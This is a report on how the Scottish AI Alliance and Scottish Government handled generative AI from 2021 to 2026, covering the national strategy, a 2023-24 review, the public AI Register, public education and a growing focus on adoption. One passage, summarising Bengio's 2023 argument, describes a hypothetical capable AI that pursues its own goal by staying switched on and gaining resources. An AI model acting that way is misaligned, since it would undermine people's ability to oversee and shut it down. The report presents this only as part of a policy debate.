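# How the Scottish AI Alliance and the Scottish Government responded to generative AI after ChatGPT

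## The Alliance, its strategy and the arrival of ChatGPT

The Scottish AI Alliance was a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, Scotland's innovation centre for data and artificial intelligence (AI). Its job was to deliver the country's first national AI strategy, which ministers published in March 2021, promising "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI. The Alliance closed in March 2026, when the five-year strategy ended.

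In November 2022, twenty months into the work, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a website where anyone can type a question or an instruction and get fluent text back. ChatGPT is generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to an instruction. The Scottish response included a review of the national approach, a public register of AI systems, courses and events for the public, and rules for public sector staff. None of this was AI legislation, largely because most of the relevant legal powers are held in London.

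### Who ran the Alliance

Ministers first planned a fairly elaborate body. The Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy*, the web edition of the 2021 document, proposed four "Circles": a Leadership Circle of senior figures who would report to ministers, a Delivery Circle to run the work, a Community Circle open to anyone interested in AI, and a Support Circle of civil servants and Data Lab staff. The government would appoint the chair. Ministers would be accountable for delivering the strategy and would report on it every year.

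A dedicated team inside The Data Lab did the Scottish AI Alliance's daily work alongside civil servants from the Scottish Government's AI policy team, according to the Alliance's staff page. The Alliance's closing report, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026), names nine people who served on the Data Lab side over the five years and five on the government side. Steph Wright of The Data Lab headed the Alliance.

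The partnership had two joint leaders, the government's Chief Data Officer and a chair appointed by ministers, as the Scottish AI Alliance explained when it launched its website. The first chair, Gillian Docherty, was chief executive of The Data Lab when she took the post. Catriona Campbell, a technology executive at the accountancy firm EY, succeeded her at the Scottish AI Summit in March 2023 (Scottish AI Alliance, *Catriona Campbell from EY announced as new chair*).

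Until 2024, a Leadership Group guided the team and set its priorities but did not manage it. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Leadership Group* page lists Tom Wilkinson, the Chief Data Officer, and Richard Lochhead, the minister for innovation, among the members. Lochhead's membership matters because he commissioned the 2023 review from the Alliance and called it independent. A five-member Governance Group then replaced the Leadership Group, with members from Google DeepMind, the law firm DLA Piper, the University of Glasgow and two technology companies. The Scottish AI Alliance's *SAIA Announce New Governance Group* also names two Senior Responsible Officers, the officials answerable for the programme: Wilkinson for the government and Heather Thomson for The Data Lab.

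The Alliance brought in outside advisers, but it existed to carry out a government strategy rather than to act as a watchdog. The government was also a large investor in its partner, The Data Lab. In a statement to the Scottish Parliament, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive artificial intelligence*, Lochhead (2023) put that investment at £24 million. The partnership has since ended, but The Data Lab's *Scottish AI Alliance* (2026) describes The Data Lab as a key partner in delivering the strategy that replaced the first one.

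### What the three words meant

The vision was for Scotland to become a leader in developing and using trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI. To support it, the Scottish Government adopted two sets of principles from international bodies and reproduced them in its *Artificial intelligence strategy*.

Five principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under these, AI should benefit people and the planet. Its designers should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, and build in safeguards such as human intervention where necessary. People should be able to understand and challenge what an AI system produces. Systems should work securely and safely throughout their lifetimes, with continual checks on risk. The organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate a system should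 be accountable for it.

The other set was nine requirements in guidance from UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children. Several apply the OECD's concerns to children, covering fairness, privacy, safety and explanations that a child can use. Others go further: governments and companies should learn what children's rights are, and AI should support children's development and include them. Adults should also prepare children for future AI and create conditions in which everyone can contribute to child-centred AI.

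The Alliance interpreted each word in three short, undated posts on its website. *What is Trustworthy AI?* says "trustworthy" means that people can trust how, when and why an organisation uses AI. They should know that AI is in use, be able to see how it contributes to a decision, get an explanation of the decision and have confidence in the reasoning behind it. The system must also be secure, and someone must monitor its risks.

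"Ethical" is defined more loosely. The Scottish AI Alliance's *What is Ethical AI?* ties it to the values of a "progressive, fair and equal Scotland", the United Nations' development goals and the National Performance Framework, the Scottish Government's list of aims for the country. It also requires respect for the law and human rights, and accountability to the people a system affects. The Alliance's *What is Inclusive AI?* defines "inclusive" as leaving no group out, with particular care for children and under-represented people, and bringing a range of voices into every stage from strategy and data gathering to design and use.

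Only the first definition comes close to a test that one could apply to a particular product, because one can check whether an organisation has disclosed its use of AI. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a chatbot suits a fair and equal Scotland. The first definition is also the hardest for ChatGPT to meet, because of how such a system produces its answers.

### How a chatbot writes, and why it makes things up

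ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which works mainly by predicting text. *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the Scottish Parliament's research service (SPICe), describes a large language model as one that uses deep learning and massive datasets to summarise, predict and generate text.

The software first splits the conversation so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers set the adjustable numbers beforehand by training the model on enormous amounts of text. They compare its predictions with the words that came next and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. Further training on sample answers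 and ratings of answers turns a model that only continues a text into one that responds to questions.

This basic procedure does not look up facts. After the words "The capital of Scotland is", "Edinburgh" gets nearly all the probability because the training text so consistently continues that way. But a user might ask for a court ruling on a narrow point of Scottish housing law. Case citations have a regular form, which the model predicts well. Its predictions about the content may be very weak, but the software still has to pick something, so the user may get a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist.

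This is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It reads as smoothly as a true statement, so the reader gets no warning. The Law Society of Scotland's *Guide to Generative AI*, written for solicitors, mentions invented case citations and answers that omit material information. The Law Society points out that asking the chatbot whether its answer is right for Scotland is not a reliable check, because that reply may be wrong too.

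Wilkinson, who tested ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for the government, gave a blunter account to Futurescot in late 2023. He thought that language models worked by "rules of thumb", averages of what people have written on the internet, with no systematic picture of how things in the world relate. He had also seen them back away from answers when he pressed them. Systems released since then are far more capable, and many can search the web before they reply, which removes some errors, but someone still has to check their answers.

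Another risk is that other people may see what the user types. A public chatbot runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives every message and may keep it, and its staff may be able to read it. The Law Society tells solicitors who buy a private system to make sure that the contract stops the vendor from accessing what they enter, which suggests that some vendors could otherwise do so. Some providers also reserve the right to train their systems on users' prompts and the answers.

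That last risk is slower than people often suppose, because the model's numbers do not change while a user chats with it. The risk arises later, if the provider trains a new version on stored conversations, because models can reproduce fragments of their training text for other users. An attacker may also try to work backwards from a model to personal details in its training data, which specialists call model inversion. Paid business versions tend to have stricter terms than free ones. The Law Society's rule is to put no personal, confidential or sensitive information into a public system, and to treat a system as public when in doubt. A council officer who pastes a resident's complaint into a free chatbot to summarise it has given that complaint to a private company.

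### A strategy for a different kind of AI

The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) contains nothing specific on generative AI, partly by design. The government chose not to focus on individual trends or innovations because the techniques were constantly evolving. The strategy defines AI as technologies that let computers perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as visual perception, speech recognition and translation. The government's glossary to the strategy explains algorithms, deep learning, expert systems, machine learning and neural networks, but has no entry for generative AI or language models. It describes deep learning as a way to classify images, text or sound. Language models existed in 2021, but few people outside the industry had used one.

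The larger difficulty was that public bodies had until then mostly commissioned or built AI for one task. Analysts on a government training scheme tested whether satellite data could improve agricultural statistics. The Care Inspectorate, which inspects care services, tried out an algorithm to spot signs of poor care early and pass them to an inspector. Marine Scotland experimented with software to count and sort fish species around possible sites for offshore wind turbines. In Aberdeen, the company Kheiron Medical developed a program on more than 80,000 sets of mammograms, in a project to find out whether it could detect small cancers that human readers might miss.

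Each of these projects had an owner who chose the task, assembled the data, and could test the results before anyone relied on them. In 2021 the government planned a register of trusted algorithms, a public sector AI charter, and smarter procurement. These measures suited such projects because they all apply when an organisation buys or builds a system.

With ChatGPT there was often no such point. Lochhead told the Scottish Parliament in June 2023 that it had reached a million users in five days, while Netflix had taken three and a half years. An official could open it in a browser and use it to draft a letter or summarise a consultation without a purchase, a project team or a manager's knowledge. Nobody had tested the model for either task, and the official's employer did not necessarily have a contract with OpenAI that allowed it to ask how the system worked. The Alliance's standard of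 trustworthiness assumes that an organisation knows it is using AI and can explain what the AI did, but an organisation whose staff used ChatGPT in this way might not know, and could explain little even if it did.

The government had promised to review its principles regularly. Docherty wrote in *Foreword*, her introduction to Scotland's first State of AI report, that the approach had to be "agile and responsive". The principles hardly needed rewriting, since accountability and transparency are as relevant to a chatbot as to software that analyses X-rays. But the strategy lacked advice that a nurse or a clerk could follow right away. Lochhead accepted in the same speech that the strategy had to evolve, and he commissioned the review.

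### What Scottish ministers could and could not do by law

The Scotland Act 1998 reserves certain matters to the UK Parliament at Westminster, and all other matters are devolved to Scotland. Westminster can also legislate on devolved matters, as the Scottish Parliament notes in a May 2026 briefing.

AI involves both matters reserved to Westminster and matters devolved to Scotland. In 2023, Lochhead listed data protection, consumer protection, equality and human rights, employment regulation, medical devices, telecommunications, financial services and self-driving cars as reserved. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Lochhead (2026) added copyright and intellectual property. The Scottish Government's responsibilities include health, education, justice, housing, transport, the environment and the economy. A Scottish health board can therefore decide whether to use an AI tool to read scans,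 but Westminster controls the medical device rules that the tool's manufacturer must meet. A council can forbid teachers to enter pupils' names into a chatbot, but the Scottish Parliament cannot change the data protection law that binds the chatbot's provider.

The division between devolved and reserved powers is less clear than these lists suggest. The Scottish Government's responsibilities include equal opportunities and consumer advocacy, and in 2024 Scotland put the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child into its own law, although Lochhead counted equality, consumer protection and human rights as reserved. Futurescot's statement that AI policy is a reserved matter is too simple for the same reason. *Scotland’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31*, a commentary from the WS Society, a Scottish lawyers' body, states more exactly that Scotland has no comprehensive AI law,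 can regulate AI in devolved areas, and must leave significant parts of the subject to Westminster.

Scottish ministers could lobby the UK Government on matters where they had no power to legislate. Lochhead told the Scottish Parliament that the UK Government's plan for hands-off regulation without new statutes might not meet Scotland's needs. Later that month, he wrote to the UK technology secretary, Chloe Smith, proposing that the UK's four nations meet to discuss AI before the prime minister's planned global summit, and offered to host the meeting in Edinburgh (Lochhead, 2023, *Artificial intelligence*).

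Scottish ministers could issue guidance to their own staff, require their agencies to publish details of the AI they used, and pay for public education without new legislation. These were the quickest options available, and they shaped most of what followed.

The question of devolved AI law remained unresolved while the Alliance existed. In March 2021 the Scottish Government promised to identify Scotland's regulatory levers within a year. Five years later, in *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, it promised to press the UK Government to put the OECD principles into law and to report by 2027 on the scope and need for AI regulation in Scotland.

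## The 2023–24 review and the public register of AI systems

### From a ministerial statement to a report

When Lochhead spoke to the Scottish Parliament on 1 June 2023, he was more worried about what generative AI could already do than about distant catastrophes. He expected it to automate many creative tasks, force a rethink of assessment in education, and help people spread convincing falsehoods and commit cybercrime. He called AI "just a tool", at least for now, and thought that talk of machines thinking for themselves still contained a lot of fiction.

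The UK Government did not take up his proposal for a four-nations meeting. It told The Herald that it was already working extensively with the devolved administrations, and Futurescot reported in 2025 that the call had gone unheeded. Steel notes in *Governing AI in the legislative gap* that Scotland was also not represented at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023.

The Scottish Government could commission a review without the UK government's agreement, but the review's purpose was never quite clear. Lochhead asked the Alliance to set out what Scotland should do to get the most from AI while controlling its risks. He told The Herald that month that he had asked it for "quick advice" on how far governments should regulate AI, and his letter to the UK technology secretary mentioned a plan to refresh the whole strategy.

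The Alliance's Leadership Group gave the work to seven volunteers from its membership, and the Scottish Government's Digital Directorate supplied officials to support them. According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Advancing AI for Scotland* (2024), the evidence came from web and literature searches, conferences, contributions from other Leadership Group members, and material left over from developing the 2021 strategy. Staff condensed it into a discussion paper under seven themes: people and society, the public sector, business, research, leadership, skills, and technical infrastructure. The volunteers worked through the paper and turned their conclusions into recommendations. They do not seem to have run a survey or held hearings of their own.

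The Alliance published the result on 26 January 2024 as an "initial report" and invited comments until 29 February. It received 52 responses, most of them broadly supportive, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Independent Review of AI in Scotland* (2024). That summary includes neither a breakdown of the replies nor the less supportive respondents' objections.

### What the review found about generative AI

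Generative AI was the main reason for the timing of the review, which states that the "genie of generative AI is out of the bottle". Its evidence on generative AI is mostly about public opinion. Google searches for ChatGPT in Scotland peaked in March 2023, four months after its release. The search data end in late August 2023, so they cannot show whether interest rose again, and they measure curiosity rather than use.

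The surveys in the Scottish AI Alliance report suggest that the British public was uneasy but far from panicked:

| Survey, all from 2023 | Result |
|---|---|
| YouGov, spring, over 2,000 adults | 17% put AI or robots among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, up 10 points in a year |
| UK survey, May, 2,011 adults | 19% optimistic about AI's effects, 35% pessimistic, 34% neutral |
| Ipsos, May to June, UK results from a 31-country survey | 65% nervous about products that use AI, 42% excited by them |
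| Office for National Statistics, November | 26% saw more risks than benefits, 16% more benefits than risks, 46% an equal balance |

In the Ipsos survey, only Australians were more nervous than people in the UK. None of these figures is specifically Scottish. The review acknowledged that it had little Scottish data and called it reasonable to infer that opinion in Scotland was much the same as elsewhere. That may well be true, but it is an assumption and a weak basis for a national policy on public trust.

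The review gives the size of one Scottish sample, 158 people in a YouGov poll about jobs. The margin of error for a sample that small is about eight percentage points. The review also seems to have misreported the poll. It reports that 64% of respondents expected automation to create more jobs than it destroys, but the YouGov article cited in its footnote is headlined "Britons think artificial intelligence will cost jobs… but not their own".

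### What it recommended

The first recommendation was to keep the 2021 vision of trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI. Another 21 followed under the seven themes, none with a budget or a deadline. Several would expand work the Alliance was already doing, such as talking to the public and learning from other countries. Others were more specific: a wider innovation programme for public services, a survey of who does AI research in Scotland, a network of "AI Champions", a stronger national brand for AI, and help for AI companies seeking investors. According to the review, many could be complete by March 2026, though its plans ran as far ahead as 2030.

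None of them mentions generative AI, ChatGPT, chatbots or language models either. The wording is so general that most of the list could have appeared in 2021. This is defensible, because the strategy had deliberately avoided individual technologies, and advice to help businesses decide whether AI suits them also applies to a ChatGPT subscription. But the reviewers knew that the UK Government had issued advice to its officials on generative AI, and they did not recommend anything similar for Scottish public bodies. They also recommended no position on regulation, although Lochhead had wanted quick advice on it.

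### How independent was it?

The review partly covered the Alliance's own work. Lochhead, who commissioned it, was listed as a member of the group that carried it out. The Alliance's chair, Catriona Campbell, led the review and was one of the seven volunteers. The officials thanked in the report include Wilkinson, the Alliance's other joint leader.

John Fotheringham, the civil servant who led the project, discloses in *AI Independent Review* (2024) that he had helped to develop the 2021 strategy and spent hours working out the Alliance's structure and role. He also recalls that the project group chose "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" as the lenses for the review. The group therefore judged the strategy by the strategy's own vision, so the favourable assessment of that vision is not surprising.

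There were good reasons for the Leadership Group to do the review itself. It had members from outside government who knew the field, and the project lead already knew the strategy's history. The group produced a report in under eight months, while an outside panel would have needed time to recruit members and learn the background. The group also published its draft recommendations and asked for criticism before sending them to ministers.

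The Scottish AI Alliance report lists "the value of the Alliance itself" among the highlights of the previous three years and raises the possibility of putting the Alliance on a "more substantive footing". It notes approvingly that a similar Swedish body has more sustainable resourcing. Its criticisms are mild and mostly concern coordination with other government strategies, the enterprise agencies and London. It does not assess whether the Alliance reacted quickly or well to ChatGPT, which an outside reviewer would surely have asked about. The review would have been more accurately described as an internal review with outside volunteers. In its 2026 strategy, the Scottish Government promised an independent Expert Advisory Board for the new national programme, AI Scotland, by 2027.

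### The missing response

The Alliance expected a formal government response in spring 2024. In his foreword to that year's State of AI report, Lochhead (2024) wrote that the government supported the recommendations, would concentrate on business, training and technical infrastructure, and would respond in full later. About a year later, a government spokesperson told Futurescot that ministers were "now at the stage of considering that review" and hoped to publish a refreshed strategy before the end of 2025. In June 2025, Lochhead (2025) promised a parliamentary committee an AI Action Plan by the end of that year. The new strategy came out in March 2026.

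The government does not appear to have published the formal response. The 2026 strategy in effect took its place, more than two years after the initial report. The Alliance and ministers did act quickly on two recommendations. The Alliance, which had recommended reviewing its own structure, replaced its Leadership Group in 2024, and ministers strengthened the AI register, which the review had recommended that public bodies use more.

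Another proposal was for an AI Trust Index for Scotland, a regular measure of public attitudes that would be used to track progress. It was not among Lochhead's priorities in 2024, and it is unclear whether anyone started work on it. It was arguably the most useful proposal on the list, since the review had just shown how little anyone knew about Scottish opinion. In March 2026 Lochhead pointed to a national engagement programme to build public trust, but without a baseline it will be hard to tell whether such a programme works.

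### What the Register records

The Scottish AI Register is a public website on which public bodies describe the AI systems they use or develop. It predates the review and grew out of a 2021 competition under CivTech, a government scheme that pays companies to solve public sector problems. Entrants had to work out how to give citizens "trust and agency" over the public sector's use of algorithms. Saidot, a Finnish start-up, won and built the site. The competition cost about £237,000, and the government had paid Saidot a further £97,000 by 2024, according to the Scottish Government's freedom of information release *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*.

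Each entry in the Register explains how a system works, what data it uses and whether any of the data are personal. It also covers who is accountable, how the organisation has assessed the system's impact and risks, and what human oversight it has. The Register is meant to follow a system from first idea to retirement, and members of the public can ask questions or comment on each one. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Develop public sector capacity for AI adoption* describes this design and the two entries on the site when it opened in March 2023. One was from the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which deals with children who may need legal protection and was investigating whether AI could help to keep them safe. The other was Connecting You Now, a tool to give disabled people better access to public services.

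Both organisations found the process helpful. Jora Gill of Connecting You Now said in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches* that the section on risk had made the team think hard about biased data and models going wrong. The head of the Children's Reporter Administration later said that registration had brought expert advice on ethics and privacy. These endorsements come from the government's and the Alliance's own publicity, so they deserve some caution, but they are specific and plausible evidence that the Register helps the people who fill it in. There is no comparable evidence that the public reads it, or trusts public bodies more as a result.

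### Who has to register

Use of the Register was voluntary at first, but on 28 March 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory, as Holyrood's *All public sector use of artificial intelligence to be registered* (2024) reported. The Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* promised that "every project using AI" would go on the Register, starting with government departments and extending in phases to the rest of the public sector. Scotland would be the first part of the UK to require this. When someone later asked for the discussions and analysis behind the decision, the Scottish Government replied that it had held no discussions about becoming the first. It said it was making registration compulsory because it was increasingly aware of AI's potential impact on citizens and wanted to lead on openness.

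Official statements since then have contradicted one another about whether public bodies must use the Register. The Scottish Government's FOI release *Public Sector organisations use of digital services* states that the Register "requires" public sector organisations to register their use of AI. But in July 2025 officials wrote that it was "currently voluntary" (Scottish Government, *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries*, 2025). They had concentrated on the government and its immediate agencies because resources were short. By December they were writing that ministers "have mandated" its use (Scottish Government, *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, 2026). Lochhead told the committee in March 2026 that use "remains mandated for the public sector".

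The current rule is "You must record relevant AI systems", which includes systems under consideration or in testing as well as those in live use. It appears in *Record your AI system*, a page of the Digital Scotland Service Manual, the Scottish Government's online guidance for people who run public services. *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector* (Fairless, 2026) announced the set of guidance that includes this page at the end of August.

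Registration appears to be compulsory under government policy but not by law. None of these statements cites an act that requires it or a penalty for ignoring it. Ministers can instruct their own departments and agencies, and the Register is mandatory for them. In the July 2025 answer, however, the Scottish Government said that ministers have no general power to call a council to account, and that councils had no legal duty to report their use of AI. A council that ignores the "must" in the Service Manual therefore breaks a rule that the government cannot enforce. Steel still called the Register voluntary in 2026, which was out of date for government departments but close to accurate for councils.

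### Why everyday chatbot use stays out of sight

The 2024 announcement covered "any use" of AI, but the rule has since become narrower. In December 2025 the Scottish Government described it as covering AI that is "not being centrally delivered", along with systems still under development. Agencies get Microsoft's Copilot in a software package from the core government, so the rule does not appear to require them to register it, though they presumably could.

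Disclosure Scotland, the agency that carries out criminal record checks, was asked, for example, to list its AI tools. It answered that it had no AI platforms or systems in use or on trial, but that its staff had access to Copilot (Scottish Government, *Disclosure Scotland's use of artificial intelligence (AI) technology*). It did not record which departments used Copilot because it was not required to do so for "individual ad-hoc use of general purpose generative AI" in daily administration. Under this interpretation, an agency can accurately report that it has no AI systems however much its staff use Copilot for such work.

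Even for other kinds of AI, the Register looks incomplete. In October 2025 officials refused a request for a list of the government's AI systems because the information was scattered across departments and would cost more than £600 to collect (Scottish Government, 2026). Compulsory registration was supposed to have started with those departments eighteen months earlier. If they had all complied, officials could have answered at least part of the request from the Register. Yet there was no other central register, and Lochhead told the committee in March 2026 that this one gave the "best overview" of AI use inside the government.

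Adding Copilot to the Register would help only a little. An entry could show that staff have the tool, what data they may put into it and who is responsible for it, but not whether an official had used it to summarise the responses to a particular consultation or whether anyone had checked the summary. It also would not cover a free chatbot that an employee used without telling anyone.

Finding out how staff use chatbots requires other methods, such as software logs, labels on documents or surveys. Futurescot surveyed 130 public sector staff in November 2026. In *Using it, not trusting it*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports from this survey that AI tools were in everyday use across Scotland's public services.

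## What the Alliance told the public, and how its message changed

### The case against panic

In the summer of 2023 the Scottish AI Alliance published *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, its fullest answer to the alarm that ChatGPT had caused. The document is undated, but it discusses a front page of The Times from June 2023 and advertises a free course "this September", which the Alliance launched in September 2023. Lochhead had just told parliament that AI was only a tool, and the Alliance said much the same.

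The Alliance argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle the full range of tasks people can, did not exist and might never exist. It described all current AI as "narrow", DeepMind's term for systems that handle a single or limited task. It conceded that ChatGPT had become more general, but pointed out that it made many mistakes while sounding confident. The Alliance also said that generative systems could not sense or act in the real world. Someone could connect one to a dangerous device, but its intelligence would not cause the harm, since a thermostat wired to a nuclear missile silo could also wipe out humanity.

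The Alliance blamed the media for much of the fear. The Times had reported that an adviser, Matt Clifford, said the world had two years to save itself, but Clifford denied saying this. The Alliance thought such stories drew largely on Hollywood plots about conscious machines, and it wanted full attention on current risks: bias, wrong decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation, malicious use and inequality. It expected a shift in jobs rather than mass unemployment, but asked how people would learn advanced skills if AI did the simple work they used to practise on.

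The Alliance was much harder on the technology industry. It said that aviation, biotechnology and nuclear power all have established safety rules, while technology companies had resisted such rules. It called releasing systems like ChatGPT without any means of preventing damage irresponsible, and compared this to selling supermarket customers a machine that can make any chemical, whether a cancer cure or a weapon. It argued that the people who design, develop and deploy AI should answer for the harm it does.

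People who put catastrophic risk first had a more serious argument than Hollywood's. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio explained the reasoning that month in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argued that human-level intelligence in a computer should be possible because brains are biological machines, and that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can. A system more capable than people could do enormous harm if it pursued a goal of its own that left out human welfare, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. A malicious person could also give it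 a destructive goal.

This argument does not involve consciousness, so the Alliance's reply largely failed to address it. The disagreement was about when such systems might arrive. If they are many decades away, talk of extinction takes attention from people harmed by biased algorithms today. But if they might arrive within years, waiting until they exist leaves too little time to learn how to control them. Clifford, whom the Alliance quoted with approval, had said that both the short-term and the long-term risks were real.

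### How the argument has aged

The claim about sensing and acting was already doubtful when the Alliance made it. In March 2023, OpenAI had announced in *ChatGPT plugins* that the chatbot could browse the web and use other companies' online services. By 2026 the Alliance's claim was plainly out of date. The Scottish Government's reasons for its new strategy included rapid developments in "agentic and autonomous AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

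Language models can also steer robots, as Google DeepMind showed in *RT-2* in July 2023, the same summer as the Alliance's article. It trained a model on text and images from the web and recordings of robots at work, and the model turned written instructions into movements of a robot arm. Technology that can draft a letter, write computer code and guide a robot is hard to call "narrow" in DeepMind's sense, whether or not it is called AGI.

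The thermostat comparison has also become less convincing. The Alliance was right that harm depends on what people connect a system to, but it also depends on how capable the system is. A thermostat can only switch something on or off, while a language model connected to other software can choose among many actions.

The passage on accountability has held up best. A company that connects a model to websites or machines has chosen to do so and should answer for what the model does there. The warnings about confident mistakes, bias and privacy are also still sound. None of this shows that the extinction argument is correct, but the Alliance had promised balanced information and was wrong to present AGI as "the realm of science fiction" when leading researchers disagreed about it. The dispute continues. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence,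 Says AI Minister* (2026) reported the UK minister's call for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

### Who took the course

Living with AI, a free five-week course, was the Alliance's main attempt to teach the public about AI. It assumed no technical knowledge and covered AI's effects on work and society. The first run ended in May 2024, and a new version opened in March 2025.

The Scottish AI Alliance's *Impact Report* (2025) reports just over 1,500 individual learners and a completion rate of 34%, against an industry average of 12.6%. If the 34% rate applies to all of them, about 510 people finished the course, in a country of about 5.5 million. The comparison with the industry average is encouraging, but the Alliance did not explain which courses the average covers, and completion rates vary with a course's length and who signs up.

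The closing report from the Scottish AI Alliance (2026) gives a much larger number: more than 17,000 "learners" with access through partner organisations. This includes everyone whose employer, college or other organisation offers the course, whether or not they opened it. The growth in partners, from two to 17 in 2025, is better evidence of demand, because each organisation chose to take the course and most had heard of it by word of mouth.

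There is less evidence about what people learned. The Alliance published positive comments from learners, one of whom valued a "trustworthy and neutral space" because media coverage was so sensational. After two of its regional conferences in 2024, it also asked attendees whether they felt more certain about AI and its impact on society. In Dundee 60% did, and in Glasgow 50%. People can feel more certain without knowing more, and a good session on generative AI might leave some people less certain.

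The Alliance engaged most deeply with children. Over three years, it worked with the charity Children's Parliament and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to teach about 140 primary school pupils about AI and their rights. The pupils wrote twelve "Calls to Action" and presented their findings at the Alliance's national summits. The closing report says 120,000 children "have benefited" from the resulting teaching pack but does not explain how they were counted.

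### Advice for business

The 2021 strategy had promised a Scottish AI Playbook, a website for anyone beginning to explore AI. After an early version and talks with businesses, the Alliance relaunched it in October 2024 for organisations new to AI. The new version offered an introductory guide, a glossary, case studies, a six-stage plan for adopting AI, and 23 resources from bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

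The relaunch shifted the Playbook's focus towards adopting AI, but the Alliance also told firms that deciding against AI could be "a perfectly valid business decision".

The Scottish AI Alliance called the Playbook "indispensable" in its 2025 report. The same report records 642 downloads of the main guide and about 200 businesses reached through workshops, which is respectable for a small team but far too few to call the Playbook indispensable. The website had received more than 15,000 visits by March 2026. According to the Scottish Government, 61.9% of the small and medium-sized Scottish businesses that answered a March 2025 survey were not using AI.

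### What panel members and artists said

The Alliance held two People's Panels in 2025, at which members of the public learned about AI, discussed it and made suggestions. The first, in March, dealt with climate. Students from the Glasgow School of Art built displays that presented AI's environmental effects as specific dilemmas, and the participants weighed the trade-offs. Generative AI was relevant mainly because the data centres that run it use large amounts of electricity and water. One of the panel's key recommendations was a "whole systems approach", which presumably means counting all of AI's effects on the climate together, both the energy it uses and the energy it might save.

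The second panel, on health and care, was a joint project with the government's Digital Health and Care Directorate. Tom Wilkinson, the Chief Data Officer, wrote in the closing report that the panels and the work with children had "directly influenced policy". But the climate panel's findings went into a short course and a set of web pages, and the report identifies no government decision that either panel changed. The Alliance itself seems to have had doubts, claiming in its 2025 report that engagement had made people better able to influence decisions on AI, "when there's political will to make that possible".

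Artists had a more direct objection to generative AI, because companies had trained models on creative work and were selling systems that could imitate it. The Alliance gave artists money and a platform without asking them to approve of the technology. It and its partners chose Kasia Molga from 79 applicants for a commission. She used generative AI to explore the journals of her dead father, a sailor, in an exhibition about grief and the oceans. At a forum in June 2024, some artists were enthusiastic about AI, while others had used their projects to show what it could not do.

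The June 2025 arts event was called "AI Can't Write Symphonies and Neither Can You". Manesh Mistry, who took part, noted the scale of the global argument over artists' rights and copyright, and was glad that the Alliance had shown "a wider perspective" on how art and AI were coming together. The Scottish AI Alliance wrote afterwards that it had wanted artists to be able to "critique, refuse or embrace" AI from first-hand experience. Artists could refuse to use AI, but the Alliance could do little about the copyright complaint because Westminster controls copyright law.

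### From values to adoption

Growth was part of the plan from the beginning. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Scotland's AI Strategy* (2021) lists "Build an AI Powerhouse" on its contents page as one of three tracks of work, and promises in its introduction to "support and enable the adoption of AI". Over the next five years, ministers and the Alliance changed the order in which they presented their aims.

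ChatGPT did not change the Scottish AI Alliance's message at first. Ivan McKee, then the responsible minister, mentioned the chatbot in his foreword to the Alliance's second State of AI report, in spring 2023. He thought that people who tried it would see how important it was "to do AI right", and he called the focus on trustworthy, ethical and inclusive AI "as relevant as ever". Gillian Docherty, the departing chair, added that inclusive AI was "a priority not a buzzword".

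A year later the emphasis had changed. In the next edition of the Scottish AI Alliance's report, Lochhead described the national goal as leadership in "safe and productive AI" and put support for business first in his list of priorities. Catriona Campbell, the new chair, kept the original three words, but she wrote that advances in generative AI had "highlighted the importance of the technology to Scotland". That is closer to promoting AI than to the previous summer's complaint about irresponsible releases.

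In January 2025, the UK Government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI. In the Scottish AI Alliance's *Our Response to the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Campbell's opening statement welcomes the plan as "a pivotal moment" and discusses talent, data centres, innovation and growth. The statement uses none of the three words, although the Alliance's introduction to the page uses them. In The Highland Times' *Scotland’s Role at The Heart of Artificial Intelligence Growth*, Lochhead's reaction also began with economic growth, but he wanted Scotland to develop AI fairly and transparently.

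Over time, the Alliance gave even public education an economic purpose. It still wanted people to question and challenge AI, but in its 2025 report it also presented an informed public as "the bedrock of a resilient economy". In January 2026 its staff were running workshops in Inverness, Dundee and Gretna for the government's programme to get businesses to adopt AI.

Steph Wright, the Alliance's head, and Jeremy Darot, the government's head of AI and data science, were unusually frank about this in the closing report. They wrote that a "broad, values-led mission" had turned into work on adoption, scale and economic potential. They called this "a reordering of priorities" rather than a rejection of ethics, and attributed it to global pressures, political cycles and the urge to compete. They also asked the next people in charge to keep asking who would benefit from growth. Their account is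 more telling than most closing statements because Darot was a serving government official.

### How much did generative AI have to do with it?

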